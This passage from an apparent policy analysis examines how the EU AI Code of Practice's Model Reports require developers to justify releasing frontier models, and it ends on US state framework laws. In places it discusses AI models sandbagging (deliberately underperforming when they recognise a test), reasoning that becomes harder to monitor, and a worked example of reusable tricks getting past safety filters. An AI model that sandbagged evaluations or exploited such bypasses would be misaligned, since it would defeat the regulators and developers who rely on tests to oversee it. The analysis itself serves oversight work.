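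Anterola and colleagues produced estimates for cyber offence, but they describe their inputs as illustrative assumptions. They found the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support a threshold. If the law required developers to state a number, they would, for now, more or less make up many of them, and the AI Office may learn more from an honest "unlikely" with reasons. This argument is much weaker for cyber offence, where there are incidents to count. The Code already requires developers to use at least state-of-the-art methods of estimation, and as those methods improve, a rating of "moderate" with no number attached should become harder to defend.

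Even with better risk estimates, the developer would still decide how much risk other people should bear. A company could estimate its risks accurately and explain its criteria clearly, yet still accept a level of danger that most Europeans would refuse. The Code requires the company to report that decision to a regulator, but not to consult the public.

### Are the choices behind safety claims hidden?

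Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that even the regulator will miss many of these choices, because developers present value judgements as technical findings. In one example, OpenAI tested the abilities of GPT-6 Astra, which it had trained to refuse dangerous requests. It counted refusals as successes, on the assumption that the model could have done the tasks. That is a decision about whether it is worse to overrate a model or underrate it. Lena also cites OpenAI's decision to release Astra after finding that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. The company relied mainly on the model's underlying alignment instead of monitoring. Another example is Anthropic's decision not to give the UK's AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release.

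For signatories, Martino Lena overstates the case in writing that developers are neither held accountable for such choices nor compelled to disclose them as decisions. Signatories must justify their acceptance criteria, as the article concedes. They must also keep a record of the key decisions in their risk assessment and, where they rely on a particular method to comply with the Code, a justification for choosing it. The AI Office can ask for both. It could therefore require OpenAI to explain why it scored refusals as it did. OpenAI would have a good answer, since the choice makes the model look more dangerous and works like an extra safety margin. Weaker monitoring would be harder for the company to justify, because the margin has to allow for safeguards that fail. These duties largely don't cover Anthropic's choice, because the Code generally requires qualified independent testers but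 doesn't entitle any particular institute to be one of them.

The AI Office gets a developer's justification for a method only if it asks, so it has to notice that there was a choice to make. The Code doesn't define an adequate justification, and two companies can explain the same decision in ways that are hard to compare. Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points in a model's life where such judgements arise, and that developers state what they decided at each one. Developers would still be free to choose, but officials would know which questions to ask and could see when one company's answer was very different from the others.

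## The EU Model Report and its justification for releasing a model

A signatory applies the rules in its framework to each model and explains the result to the AI Office in a Model Report. The central part of the report is the developer's justification for its decision to proceed with the model, which Measure 7.2 of the Code requires.

A developer normally writes one report per model, but a single report may cover several models if officials could not understand the developer's work on one without reading about the others. The developer may refer to information it has already given the AI Office instead of repeating it. Small and mid-sized companies may go into less detail if they lack the staff or money for more.

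### What Measure 7.2 requires

Samwald and colleagues divide the measure into three points. The first requires the developer to give a "detailed justification" of why the model's systemic risks are acceptable and to set out the safety margins it applied. The Code allows a release only after the developer has found the risks acceptable, so every report on a newly released model should conclude that they are. Officials therefore learn little from the conclusion and have to examine the reasons.

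"Acceptable" here means acceptable under the criteria that the developer has justified in its framework, so the full argument is split between the framework and the report. An official who thinks a risk tier is too high has to challenge the framework, or the report if they think the developer tested the model badly.

The Code gives no fixed meaning to "detailed". One of its recitals says the level of detail should be proportionate to the risk, so a developer can presumably write less about a model well behind the frontier than about one that finds flaws in power-grid software. But the Code refers specifically to safety margins, so a company has to state the allowances it made, not just that it was cautious.

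The second point requires the developer to list the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which the justification would no longer hold. If one of them occurs, the developer has to update the report. Conditions are much more useful when the company's staff can measure them, as with "Testers get more than 15% of harmful requests past our filters." A condition like "Our safeguards become ineffective" would undo the justification for almost any model, but nobody could say when it had happened.

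*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains why such conditions are hard to foresee. Other companies build models into agents, systems that pursue goals with little human supervision, and choose the agents' tools and settings, so the model's developer cannot fully anticipate the resulting risks. The developer could therefore omit a condition that later turned out to matter and still have complied with the Code. It can reduce this problem by listing broad conditions, such as a customer connecting the model to industrial equipment, without predicting which customer will do so.

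Third, the developer must describe how it decided to proceed, including whether outsiders such as governments had any input, and whether and how input from independent evaluators informed the decision. If an outside tester recommended a month's delay and the company released the model anyway, the company would have to describe what part the tester's input played, but the measure does not expressly require it to explain why it rejected the advice. A good decision process is at most weak evidence that the model is safe, because a careful committee can still reach the wrong conclusion.

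### The model's intended use and the wider risk landscape

A safety case concerns a stated use and setting, and Measure 7.1 requires the developer to provide much of that context. The developer must describe the model's design, training, abilities and tendencies, and how it differs from the company's other models. The developer must also describe how people have used the model and how it expects them to use it, including any use in developing, overseeing or testing other models.

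The developer has to cover each version of the model separately where the safeguards or risks differ. For example, a company might sell a heavily filtered version to the public and a less restricted one to security firms. An argument that relies on the filters would cover only the public version.

Measure 7.1 also requires a model specification, which sets out how the developer intends the model to behave. It includes the principles the model should follow, how the model should rank them when they conflict, and the topics on which it should refuse to help. The developer must also provide the system prompt, which is the set of instructions the model receives before a user's first message.

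GovAI's policy brief *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* suggests ways to judge whether a specification is complete. A specification should include every intended principle, priority and refusal topic that could significantly affect systemic risk. Officials could look for gaps by comparing it with the company's advertising, its framework and the tests in its Model Report. If a company advertised a model to professional hackers but the specification didn't mention hacking requests, for example, the AI Office would have good reason to ask why.

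Measure 7.5 has a different purpose. It requires information that the AI Office needs to understand material changes in the risk landscape, even if they don't make this particular model more dangerous. The Code's examples include:

- scaling laws (regular relationships between a model's performance and the resources used to train it) that suggest new ways to improve models;
- new designs that greatly improve efficiency or capability;
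- written reasoning by the model that humans find harder to read;
- techniques that make it easier to train a model across many separate sites.

If a developer finds a way to train equally capable models with a tenth of the computation, other companies could soon use the technique to build dangerous models below the EU's compute threshold, even if the developer's own new model is safe. The AI Office would want to know about that early. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to read, and a change like this can also weaken the justification for the model itself if the developer relies on reading the reasoning to catch misbehaviour.

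### Delivery and the interim report

A developer must give the AI Office access to the Model Report by the time it places the model on the EU market, but it does not have to wait for a reply. Officials should see the framework, which contains the acceptance criteria, about a week before release, at least for a developer's first model under the Code. This is because the developer must approve the framework two weeks before release and share it within five business days. Officials might not see the argument about the model itself until release day.

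The developer can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith and the developer sends an interim report without delay. The interim report must contain everything that Measures 7.2 and 7.5 require. Gardhouse and colleagues mention the good-faith condition but not the interim report, so their account makes the exception look more generous than it is.

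If a company released a model on Monday, February 1, 2027, its full report could arrive as late as February 22. The justification, the conditions under which it would no longer hold and the account of the decision would still be due on release. The parts that could come later include the model description, the test results and the outside evaluators' reports. For three weeks, officials might have the justification without most of the evidence for it, while customers were using the model.

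The delay should only give the company time to write up its evidence, because the Code requires a full risk assessment before release. The justification should also come before release, because a company that could send its reasons three weeks later could adapt them to what had happened since. If officials doubt an interim report, they can ask for the detailed descriptions of tests and safeguards that signatories must keep ready.

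### A written justification for the cyber-offence example

The developer in the hypothetical cyber-offence case treated its model as having reached the risk tier and added identity checks, filters and monitoring. Skilled testers still got 15% of harmful requests past the filters. Suppose also that a large-scale attack takes six successful requests, the monitoring system suspends an account after five blocked requests, and the identity checks prevent the customer from opening another. The developer could then write the cyber part of its justification as follows.

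| Part | What the developer writes | Words in the Code that require it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | With these safeguards, the risk that the model enables a large-scale cyberattack is acceptable. | "the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable" (7.2) |
| Safety margin | The model scored 38%. We added 8 points for weak elicitation and 7 for later improvement, and treated the total of 53% as above our 50% tier. | "details of the safety margins incorporated" (7.2) |
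| Argument | An attacker would need six successful requests, but we suspend an account after five blocked ones. At a 15% success rate, very few attackers would finish. | "detailed justification" (7.2) |
| Evidence | Results of the 200 challenges, records from three earlier models, and tests of the filters, identity checks and monitoring. | "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks" (7.3) |
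| Failing conditions | Testers get more than 15% of harmful requests past the filters, suspended customers open new accounts, or the model reaches our next cyber tier. | "reasonably foreseeable conditions" (7.2) |
| Decision | The research head proposed the release, the chief risk officer reviewed it and the chief executive approved it. Outside testers' results led us to use 85% as the filters' success rate. | "how the decision to proceed" was made (7.2) |

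At first glance, the suspensions make a successful attack much less likely. Without them, an attacker could keep trying and would need about 40 requests on average to get six past the filters. With them, the chance of getting six through before the fifth block is about 0.14%.

But that calculation assumes that each request is independent. Someone who finds wording that defeats a filter may be able to use it again. If one success made every later request succeed, the attacker would need only one success in the first five attempts, which has a probability of 1 − 0.85^5, or about 56%. The same test result therefore supports a risk of either one in 700 or more than one in two, depending on an assumption that the developer never wrote down.

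The developer would need similar arguments for the other systemic risks and for the overall risk.

### How close this comes to a safety case

The Model Report does well on the first four of the five questions. The developer must claim that the risk is acceptable, give reasons, attach evidence (with some exemptions) and state what would invalidate the claim. The report does less well on the fifth question, whether the justification can be rejected. The AI Office can dispute the justification, but no official has to accept it before the developer releases the model.

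A full safety case would still add several things, including an explicit structure like the layers of claims in Kelly's industrial press example. The Code doesn't ask developers to set out their reasoning in steps or to match each test result to a step. A company could send 20 pages of reasons and 300 pages of results and leave officials to work out how they connect, which is the fault Kelly found in many real safety cases. In the cyber example, a structured argument would include the claim that a successful trick does not keep working, and the developer would then have noticed that it had no evidence for this.

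The Code requires a risk estimate and a safety margin, but it doesn't require the developer to state how likely its reasoning is to be right. A developer could also include this. Suppose the cyber developer is 80% confident that each attempt is independent and thinks there is a 20% chance that one successful trick unlocks everything. The overall chance that a skilled attacker succeeds is then about 11%, almost all of it from the case in which the attempts aren't independent. A report that assumed independence would give only 0.14%.

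The Code also does not expressly require developers to seek out and answer objections to their own justification. They must state the conditions under which it would no longer hold, but this is a poor substitute because it concerns later changes, and a reusable trick could defeat the model's filters on the day of release. Other parts of the Code may still reveal such a problem, since the safety margin must allow for people getting round the safeguards and outside evaluators may find the trick.

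There is a reasonable case for not prescribing a format. Developers could treat a compulsory diagram of claims and evidence as another form to fill in, and a neat diagram can contain a bad argument. The AI Office can also interpret the existing wording strictly, since the Code's measures are to be read in light of their purpose of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. An official could reasonably conclude that a justification that ignores reusable tricks is not "detailed", but the developer could reply that the Code did not require it to address them. An express duty to answer objections would remove that excuse without requiring any particular format.

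### How the justification duty changed during drafting

The term "safety case" does not appear in the first or second draft's rules on these reports, or in the final Measure 7.2, although the second draft came close to describing one.

The first draft appeared on November 14, 2024, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024). The draft called the Model Report a Safety and Security Report and made it the basis for decisions about developing and deploying a model. The developer had to include any cost-benefit analysis it used to justify a deployment. It also had to give the AI Office the same report it used internally to make the decision.

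The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in December 2024, required a "clear chain of reasoning" from the evidence to the "safety and security claim(s)" that the developer used to justify deployment. The developer also had to state when its conclusions would no longer hold. These requirements covered the main parts of a safety case. The report had to be detailed enough for the AI Office to assess the developer's methods, and the developer had to explain why it was.

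The drafters removed the rule about using the same report internally. Some respondents had called it onerous and warned that it would harm companies' internal decisions. Legal departments, for example, might insist on approving research into systemic risks before staff could begin it. This was a serious concern, since researchers may be less candid if they know a regulator will read their work. However, a company can now make its decision using one document and write another for the AI Office afterwards, which makes the "paper safety" that Feakins and colleagues describe more likely. The duty to explain how the company made its decision only partly offsets this.

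The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) dropped the second draft's numerical performance indicators and "sharpened" the reporting commitments instead. The second draft had proposed, for instance, that developers compare the risk with and without safeguards for 100% of the risks they identified. It had no indicator for the quality of developers' reasoning, so the change affected the evidence more than the justification.

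The final text of July 2025 replaced the chain of reasoning with a "detailed justification". It added requirements to give details of safety margins and to describe how the developer decided to proceed. But it no longer expressly required developers to connect their evidence to their claims, and it limited the conditions under which the justification would fail to foreseeable ones. It also left out the second draft's test for the level of detail, although one of the Code's general objectives is to let the AI Office assess compliance.

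Benefits also gradually disappeared from the justification. The first draft allowed a cost-benefit analysis to support a deployment that would otherwise not go ahead, and the second encouraged developers to consider benefits. Measure 7.2 mentions only risks, so its wording gives no support to a company that defends a dangerous model by arguing that it might speed up medical research.

### How researchers and the AI Office interpret the duty

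Researchers differ over how much weight they give the justification. CSET describes it as an explanation of why the developer determined the risks to be acceptable, supported by documentation of how it identified, analysed and mitigated them. This reading restores an explicit link between reasons and evidence, which the final text leaves implicit. But it is weaker than the Code, which calls for an explanation of why the risks are acceptable, not just why the developer decided they were. Under CSET's reading, a company could truthfully explain how it reached a careless decision without giving any reason to believe that its model is safe.

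Gardhouse and colleagues summarise the Model Report as a record of test results and the developer's safeguards, without mentioning the justification for releasing the model. But they discuss the Code's wider approach, in which developers choose measures they consider "appropriate" or state of the art and justify their choices. They accept that this flexibility may help the rules adapt, but argue that it invites conflicting interpretations and makes enforcement harder.

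The cyber example supports their concern. One company might assume that attackers' attempts are independent, while another might assume that a trick that works once will keep working. Both could describe their justifications as detailed, and the AI Office would have to explain why the first company's was inadequate without having an agreed example of a good one.

In November 2025, the European Commission published a template for reporting serious incidents involving systemic-risk models (MLex, 2025), but it doesn't appear to have published one for Model Reports. METR's unofficial template includes a section on what these reports should contain. An official worked example of a justification, with one argument the AI Office considered adequate and one it did not, would probably help more than a list of headings.

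For now, signatories can discuss the Code in a Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs to encourage consistent application of the Code, according to the European Commission. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* describes the taskforce's third meeting, which covered forecasts of future capabilities and scenarios for harmful manipulation.

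The fourth meeting, on July 17, 2026, dealt more directly with what can justify a release. Participants discussed "marginal-risk" clauses in developers' frameworks, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). These clauses cover cases where a company considers advancing its models' capabilities because a competitor has deployed a potentially unsafe system. The AI Office held that companies should use them only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

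Under the Code, the question is whether the risks from a developer's own model are acceptable, and a rival's recklessness doesn't make them acceptable. Suppose a rival of the cyber developer releases an equally capable model with no filters. The developer could argue that its own filters now achieve very little, because attackers will use the rival's model. This argument has some merit, since what matters to a potential victim is how much the developer's model adds to the danger. But it may add more than it seems to, for example if the rival withdraws its model or attackers find the two more useful together. If such marginal-risk arguments were routine, two companies could also each cite the other's release as a reason to weaken their safeguards.

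## The evidence an EU Model Report must contain

The cyber developer's justification depended on the assumption that attackers' attempts are independent, which the developer had not tested. An official can find such a gap by comparing the developer's reasons with its evidence. Measure 7.3 of the Code lists the evidence about the developer's own work that must go into the Model Report, and Measure 7.4 covers reports by outsiders.

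### What each item lets a reader check

| Evidence under Measure 7.3 | What an official can check |
|---|---|
| How the developer searched for risks beyond the four specified ones | Whether it missed a risk or dismissed one too quickly |
| Assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into products | Whether the tests resemble real use |
| Results of risk modelling | Which steps lead from the model to harm, and whether the developer tested them |
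| Risk estimates, with and without safeguards | How much the verdict depends on the safeguards |
| All relevant test results, with the methods | Whether the developer picked an easy test or a lucky result |
| Random samples of inputs and outputs | Whether the scores match what the model did |
| Access and resources given to testers | Whether the testers had a fair chance of finding problems |
| Safeguards and their limits | Where protection is likely to fail |
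| Plans for the next six months | How soon the assessment may be out of date |

Risk modelling traces the paths by which a model could cause harm. If the developer modelled a power-grid attack in five stages but tested only the first two, an official can ask about the other three. In the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, Campos (2025), founder of the risk-management organisation SaferAI, said companies had almost never published the scenarios behind their thresholds, which made the thresholds hard to criticise.

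Comparing risk with and without safeguards shows how much a low final estimate depends on them. Suppose one developer puts the yearly chance of a major attack at 5% without safeguards, when the model's abilities are fully drawn out, and at 1% with them. A second developer's figures are 1.2% and 1%. If the safeguards failed, the first model's risk would be five times as high, while the second's would barely change. Campos expected governments to receive estimates of roughly this kind, as ranges of probability. If a developer gives its estimates only in words, officials may learn only that safeguards reduce a risk from "critical" to "moderate".

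The developer must report all test results relevant to understanding the risks. If its model scored 38%, 44% and 51% on three runs of the cyber challenges, it can't report only the first run. It must also explain how it scored the tests and compare the results across model versions, across test settings and, where possible, with human performance. Martino Lena counts when to stop testing among the choices developers do not have to disclose. A description of how the developer ran each test should reveal some of this, such as how long the testers worked, but Measure 7.3 doesn't expressly require the developer to explain why it thought that was long enough.

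For each relevant evaluation, the developer must supply at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. Because the samples are random, the developer can't show only its best examples. The developer must also include any run that materially affects how people understand a risk.

Five samples will catch only common faults. Suppose the testing software crashed in 20 of the 200 cyber challenges and recorded each crash as a failure by the model. The model would then have solved 76 of the 180 challenges it attempted, or 42% rather than the reported 38%. Five random samples would have about a 41% chance of including at least one of those crashes. An official would need about 29 samples for a 95% chance of finding a fault that affects one run in ten. The AI Office can ask for a "sufficiently large number" of samples, so officials can best use the first five as a quick check to decide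 where to look further.

### The limits of safeguards

The developer must describe its safety measures, explain how they meet the Code's standard, and state their limits. Part of that standard is that the measures hold up against people who try to defeat them. The Code's example of a limit is that training a model on examples of bad behaviour may make later bad behaviour harder to spot. For the cyber developer, an honest statement of limits would include the possibility that a trick that gets past the measures once will keep working.

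Even a measured success rate can mislead, because it depends on how skilled the testers were and how long they had. The developer's filters stopped 85% of harmful requests from skilled testers, but testers who get a month may well find a trick that testers with two days would miss. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, published in June 2026, found no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work or to compare them across models. The Code does require developers to test a safeguard more thoroughly the more their verdict depends on it. Since the cyber developer's whole case depends on filters, identity checks and monitoring, it should test these at least as thoroughly as it tests the model's hacking ability.

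Safeguards that run on the company's servers also no longer protect the model if someone steals its weights. The report must therefore set out a Security Goal, which names the attackers the developer intends to keep out, and explain how the developer's security meets that goal. The goal must cover insiders and outside groups without state backing. The Code describes such a group as about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. These security duties do not apply to a model that is less capable than one anyone can already download.

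In the last item, the developer describes how it intends to develop the model further over the next six months (including with the help of other AI models), how later models may differ, and which new safeguards it plans. Officials can check these plans against the forecasts in the developer's framework.

### The quality standard for tests

Appendix 3 of the Code requires the full assessment before release to meet a three-part standard of "high scientific and technical rigour". This standard does not apply to the lighter tests during training.

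**Internal validity** means that a result is as accurate as possible within the test itself. The crashes in the cyber example would violate it by making the model look weaker than it is. If solutions to some challenges had leaked into the training data, the model could solve those challenges from memory and look stronger. Developers can show internal validity with large samples, repeated runs and close inspection of the model's outputs.

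**External validity** means that a test result is a reasonable guide to the model's behaviour outside the test. A hacking challenge usually has a known solution and no defender, whereas a real target, such as a power company, may notice the attack. The developer can document such differences and test the model in varied settings.

A near-perfect score on a biology quiz shows much less about a model's danger than it seems to. According to Anterola and colleagues, models already help people so much with biological information that scores on tests of it are near their ceiling. But the help models give across the whole chain of steps to a weapon is low and uncertain, and it doesn't rise steadily from one model to the next.

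**Reproducibility** means that other researchers get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions. A developer can show this by securely giving the AI Office its test materials or by having outsiders repeat the work. The strongest biological tests are expert uplift trials, which measure how much a model improves experts' performance on relevant tasks. Anterola and colleagues found that only Anthropic was running them. The trials had no standard form, and outsiders could not replicate them.

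Shared guidance on good evaluation practice could make the standard easier to apply. An international network of government AI institutes, which includes the EU, completed its first such guidance in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

### Drawing out what a model can do

Even a carefully run test can fail to reveal everything a model can do or tends to do, a problem called under-elicitation. The Code therefore requires developers to draw out a model's full abilities and tendencies with methods that are at least state of the art, such as giving the model more computing time, better tools and extra training for the task.

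The Code sets two minimum standards for testing. Testers must match the skill of the people who might misuse the model in the developer's risk scenarios. If a scenario involves a criminal group that builds its own hacking tools around the model, typing questions into a chat window is not an adequate test. Tests must also match the model's expected use, including any tools the developer knows customers already connect to similar models.

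Outside testers with better tools outscored the cyber developer's own staff on each of its last three models, and the developer responded by widening its safety margin. But the duty to use state-of-the-art elicitation is separate from the duty to leave a margin, so an official could reasonably ask why the developer didn't adopt the outsiders' tools after the first or second time.

Developers must also minimise the risk that a model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. A model may underperform when it recognises a test, and its low score would then look like evidence of safety. Anterola and colleagues raise this possibility about Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, whose biological uplift results dipped, though the dip could also reflect a real difference in ability. Campos warned in 2025 that models' awareness of their situation could drastically undermine the value of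 evaluations. The Code suggests techniques for reducing a model's ability to evade oversight, but a developer that can't rule out sandbagging should at least widen its safety margin.

Testers need enough time and access to evaluate a model well. Under the Code, 20 business days or more is appropriate for most risks and methods. Where appropriate, testers should also get the model's written reasoning, its internal activity and a version with the fewest safeguards. They need that version because they learn little from a refusal about what the model could do if someone got past its training.

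### Independent external evaluators

In addition to its own testing, a developer must have qualified independent evaluators test the model for each systemic risk. Outside evaluation isn't required if the model is "similarly safe or safer", or if the developer can't find a qualified evaluator despite searching early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and justify in the Model Report why it had no outside evaluator.

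The second exception leaves room for abuse because the Code doesn't set terms for the public call. A developer could offer so little money or demand such strict secrecy that no suitable evaluators apply, then claim that it had tried to find them. But the AI Office could ask to see the offer, and it would have good reason to doubt a failed search if the developer's competitors were hiring evaluators easily.

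An evaluator needs expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and adequate information security. To be independent, it must not rely on the developer for funding, operations or management, and must be free to reach its own conclusions. The developer may not store or analyse the evaluator's test runs without express permission, because the developer could otherwise learn the questions and train a later model to answer them.

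Under Measure 7.4, the Model Report must include any available reports from outside evaluators and explain why the developer chose them. These reports can expose errors that the developer's own staff share, such as using weak tools or assuming that a model can't do a task because it refused to. The evaluators may also send the AI Office their own account of the access and resources they received. Finding nothing after three days with a heavily filtered model is much weaker evidence than finding nothing after a month with an unfiltered version.

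Measure 7.4 requires developers to include reports only if they are "available", and only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. A developer might argue that its contract with an evaluator prevents it from including an unfavourable report. That argument is harder to defend because the developer must also report all relevant test results, and the evaluator's scores would still be relevant even if its written conclusions stayed confidential.

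After release, the developer must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards. It can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the Code's conditions, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. These evaluators could well find what the first group missed, but customers will already be using the model.

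### Who is qualified and independent?

Evaluators usually depend on developers for access and often for payment, so "no financial dependence" is difficult to apply. A fee for one test probably doesn't create such dependence. A small firm that earned 60% of its income from one laboratory would have an obvious reason to avoid upsetting that laboratory, even if no contract required particular conclusions.

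The AI Office has started developing a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), published in June, invited experts to a workshop on the subject, and 19 organisations took part on July 15. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October, reports that participants generally welcomed the proposal but raised questions and concerns. They suggested clarifications to the scoring system and criteria for judging financial and management independence. The AI Office said its views may change, so developers do not yet have a settled standard. The workshop did not cover experts whom the Commission appoints for its own evaluations.

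The AI Office is also looking at evaluators who work inside the company. The European Commission's *Call for participants* of November 27, 2026, announces a workshop in January 2027 on "embedded evaluation", in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. The workshop's questions include how long evaluators should stay, what they may publish, and how a report should indicate that the developer has removed something.

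Embedded evaluators could examine things that can't be tested through an external connection. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that they first examine how a company monitors its internal AI agents, what those agents are allowed to do, and whether its models are aligned. It also calls for continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear way to escalate problems.

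Closer access also makes it harder for evaluators to stay independent, since someone who spends a year among a company's staff may come to think like them. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, would bar developers from owning or governing their evaluators, doing other significant business with them, or making payment depend on the findings. It also calls for several organisations to be involved, all free to say where they disagree with each other and with the company.

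The Code doesn't mention embedded evaluation. But it requires state-of-the-art model evaluations and adequate access for evaluators, so the AI Office could eventually expect embedded evaluation for some risks without a change to the Code.

### The "similarly safe or safer" route

A developer can avoid outside testing if it shows that a new model is no more dangerous than one it already understands. It makes this comparison separately for each systemic risk.

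The older model, called the safe reference model, must meet three conditions. It must either have been on the market before the Code's publication or have gone through the full risk assessment and had its Model Report delivered to the AI Office. The developer must know enough about the model, which the Code assumes is true of the developer's own models. There must be no other reasonable grounds to think that the model's risks are unacceptable.

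The developer must then show that:

- it foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm;
- the new model scores no higher on relevant, state-of-the-art lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error or a minor gain that doesn't materially increase the risk;
- no known difference between the models, such as new tools or weaker safeguards, could foreseeably make the new one materially more dangerous.

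If the comparison succeeds, the developer doesn't need outside evaluators for that risk before release and doesn't have to give them free access to study the model afterwards. If the model is similarly safe for every identified risk, the developer also doesn't have to make regular six-monthly updates to the Model Report. The developer doesn't have to publish a summary of the report either.

Campos describes the clause as "pretty broad ranging". In his example, Anthropic trains a large model, Opus, and two smaller ones, Sonnet and Haiku. If it can show that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to the others, most of its work goes into Opus. This is a sensible use of the rule, because outside testers probably learn more from a second month with Opus than from a month with Haiku. But each smaller model still needs a risk assessment, a Model Report and a justification, so Campos goes too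 far in saying that these models would involve very few specific duties. The developer may reuse earlier work that remains appropriate and cover related models in one report.

### Can a developer use the route to avoid a new argument?

Developers mostly can't misuse the comparison with an earlier model to justify the most capable new models. A model that is clearly better at hacking than its predecessor should score higher on the benchmarks and so fail the comparison. The main opportunities for misuse lie in a series of smaller improvements from one model to the next.

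Suppose a reference model scores 20% on a cyber benchmark. Its successor scores 22%, which the developer calls a minor gain with no material effect on risk. The successor has its own Model Report, so it can serve as the reference for the next model, which scores 24%. After six such steps the score is 32%, and no outside evaluator has tested any of the six new models for cyber risk. The Code doesn't expressly require developers to compare new models with the original reference, or to choose a reference model that outside evaluators have tested.

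The developer must still check every model against the risk tiers, which limits the damage. Officials could also reject the sixth comparison because the Code requires a wide safety margin for uncertainty. It would be simpler to require every reference model to have had outside testing itself, and this would add little work for a family of models released together.

Equal scores can also hide real differences. If both models score 98% on a biology quiz, the quiz can't show which gives better practical help. Such a saturated test arguably isn't state of the art, but the developer chooses the benchmark first and the AI Office can object later. Benchmarks of ability are even less useful for assessing the risk of loss of control, which also depends on a model's tendencies.

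Any mistake in the old model's justification also carries over to the new model. If the cyber developer never considered reusable tricks, its next model could be "similarly safe" and have the same vulnerability. Once someone finds that vulnerability, the older model may no longer qualify as a safe reference. If it doesn't, the developer has six months to find another reference or complete the work it skipped, but its general duty to keep risks acceptable still applies during that time.

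A reference model from before July 2025 may never have had a Model Report. The new model must have one, and in it the developer must explain how both models meet the conditions. That explanation is partly a new argument, but showing that the new model is no worse than one the developer sold in early 2025 is weak evidence unless the developer can also show why the older model was acceptable.

### Comparing biological risks across developers

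GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, found that biological-risk evaluations are hard to compare because developers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. This is also a problem for officials who receive Model Reports from several companies.

The choice of baseline can greatly change the result. Suppose 40% of novices complete a laboratory planning task with a model's help, 25% with a search engine and 10% with no help. A developer could report that its model quadruples the success rate compared with no help, or that it adds 15 percentage points compared with a search engine. The Code requires developers to compare scores with human baselines where applicable, but doesn't specify who those people should be or what help they should have.

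GovAI also found that evaluations focus on the standard public version of a model and cover other versions less consistently, such as those offered to selected users through trusted access programmes. The Code already requires developers to describe how risks and safeguards differ between versions, so stricter enforcement could fix part of this. The third problem was that outsiders could see little of how developers monitor and respond to new biological-risk findings, before or after release.

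The study makes nine recommendations and gives priority to five:

- evaluate the biological risks of trusted access programmes;
- set up processes for monitoring, escalation and incident reporting after release;
- report how well safeguards work and how they hold up against attempts at biological misuse;
- link each capability threshold to a named response;
- report biological uplift in a standard format.

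The standard format would probably make the most immediate difference to the AI Office. If every developer had to report success rates for the same kinds of people with no help, with a search engine and with the model, officials could calculate for themselves how much the model adds over either alternative. However, a fixed test goes out of date, and developers may train for it. GovAI notes that some of its recommendations need new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code. A shared format is likely one of them, since no developer can make its results comparable with its competitors' by changing only its own report.

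## Frameworks and transparency reports under US state laws

California, New York and Illinois require far less reasoning than the Code, because none of their laws makes a developer argue that a model's risks are acceptable. Lawmakers considered stronger rules. A 2025 draft of California's law would have made some developers publish their reasons for releasing a model, and the legislatures of California and New York each passed a bill to ban the release of unreasonably risky models.

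### What a framework must describe

The main duties under SB 53 are in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that describes how it "approaches" ten topics:

1. using national and international standards and industry best practices;
2. setting thresholds to identify models whose capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
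3. applying safeguards based on the results of those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and the adequacy of the safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company;
5. using third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new transparency report;
7. protecting the weights of unreleased models;
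8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry out these processes;
10. managing catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets round its oversight.

"Implement" and "comply with" require the developer to follow its own text. "Describes" and "approaches" set a low standard for what that text must contain, because the list names topics to cover rather than practices to adopt. A developer that wrote "We use outside testers when our own staff lack the expertise" would have described its approach to third parties, even if its staff never acknowledged lacking expertise and it therefore never used outside testers.

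The topics on thresholds and safeguards follow the pattern of the companies' earlier voluntary policies. Unlike the Code, California's law does not require the thresholds to be measurable or justified. None of the ten topics covers how much risk may remain after safeguards, which the Code addresses through its acceptance criteria.

In SB 53's findings, reproduced by AGORA, the legislature calls for "standardized" and "objective reporting", but the law standardises only the ten topics that a framework must cover. Two frameworks can cover all ten and still be hard to compare.

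### The review before a decision to deploy

The topic that comes closest to an argument is "reviewing assessments and adequacy of mitigations as part of the decision to deploy". It implies that someone at the company looks at the test results and safeguards together and considers whether the safeguards are enough.

Suppose two developers cover this topic as follows:

- **Company A:** "Senior leaders review test results and safeguards before each major release."
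- **Company B:** "Our safety committee must conclude in writing that the safeguards stop skilled testers in at least 99% of attempts. Otherwise we do not release the model."

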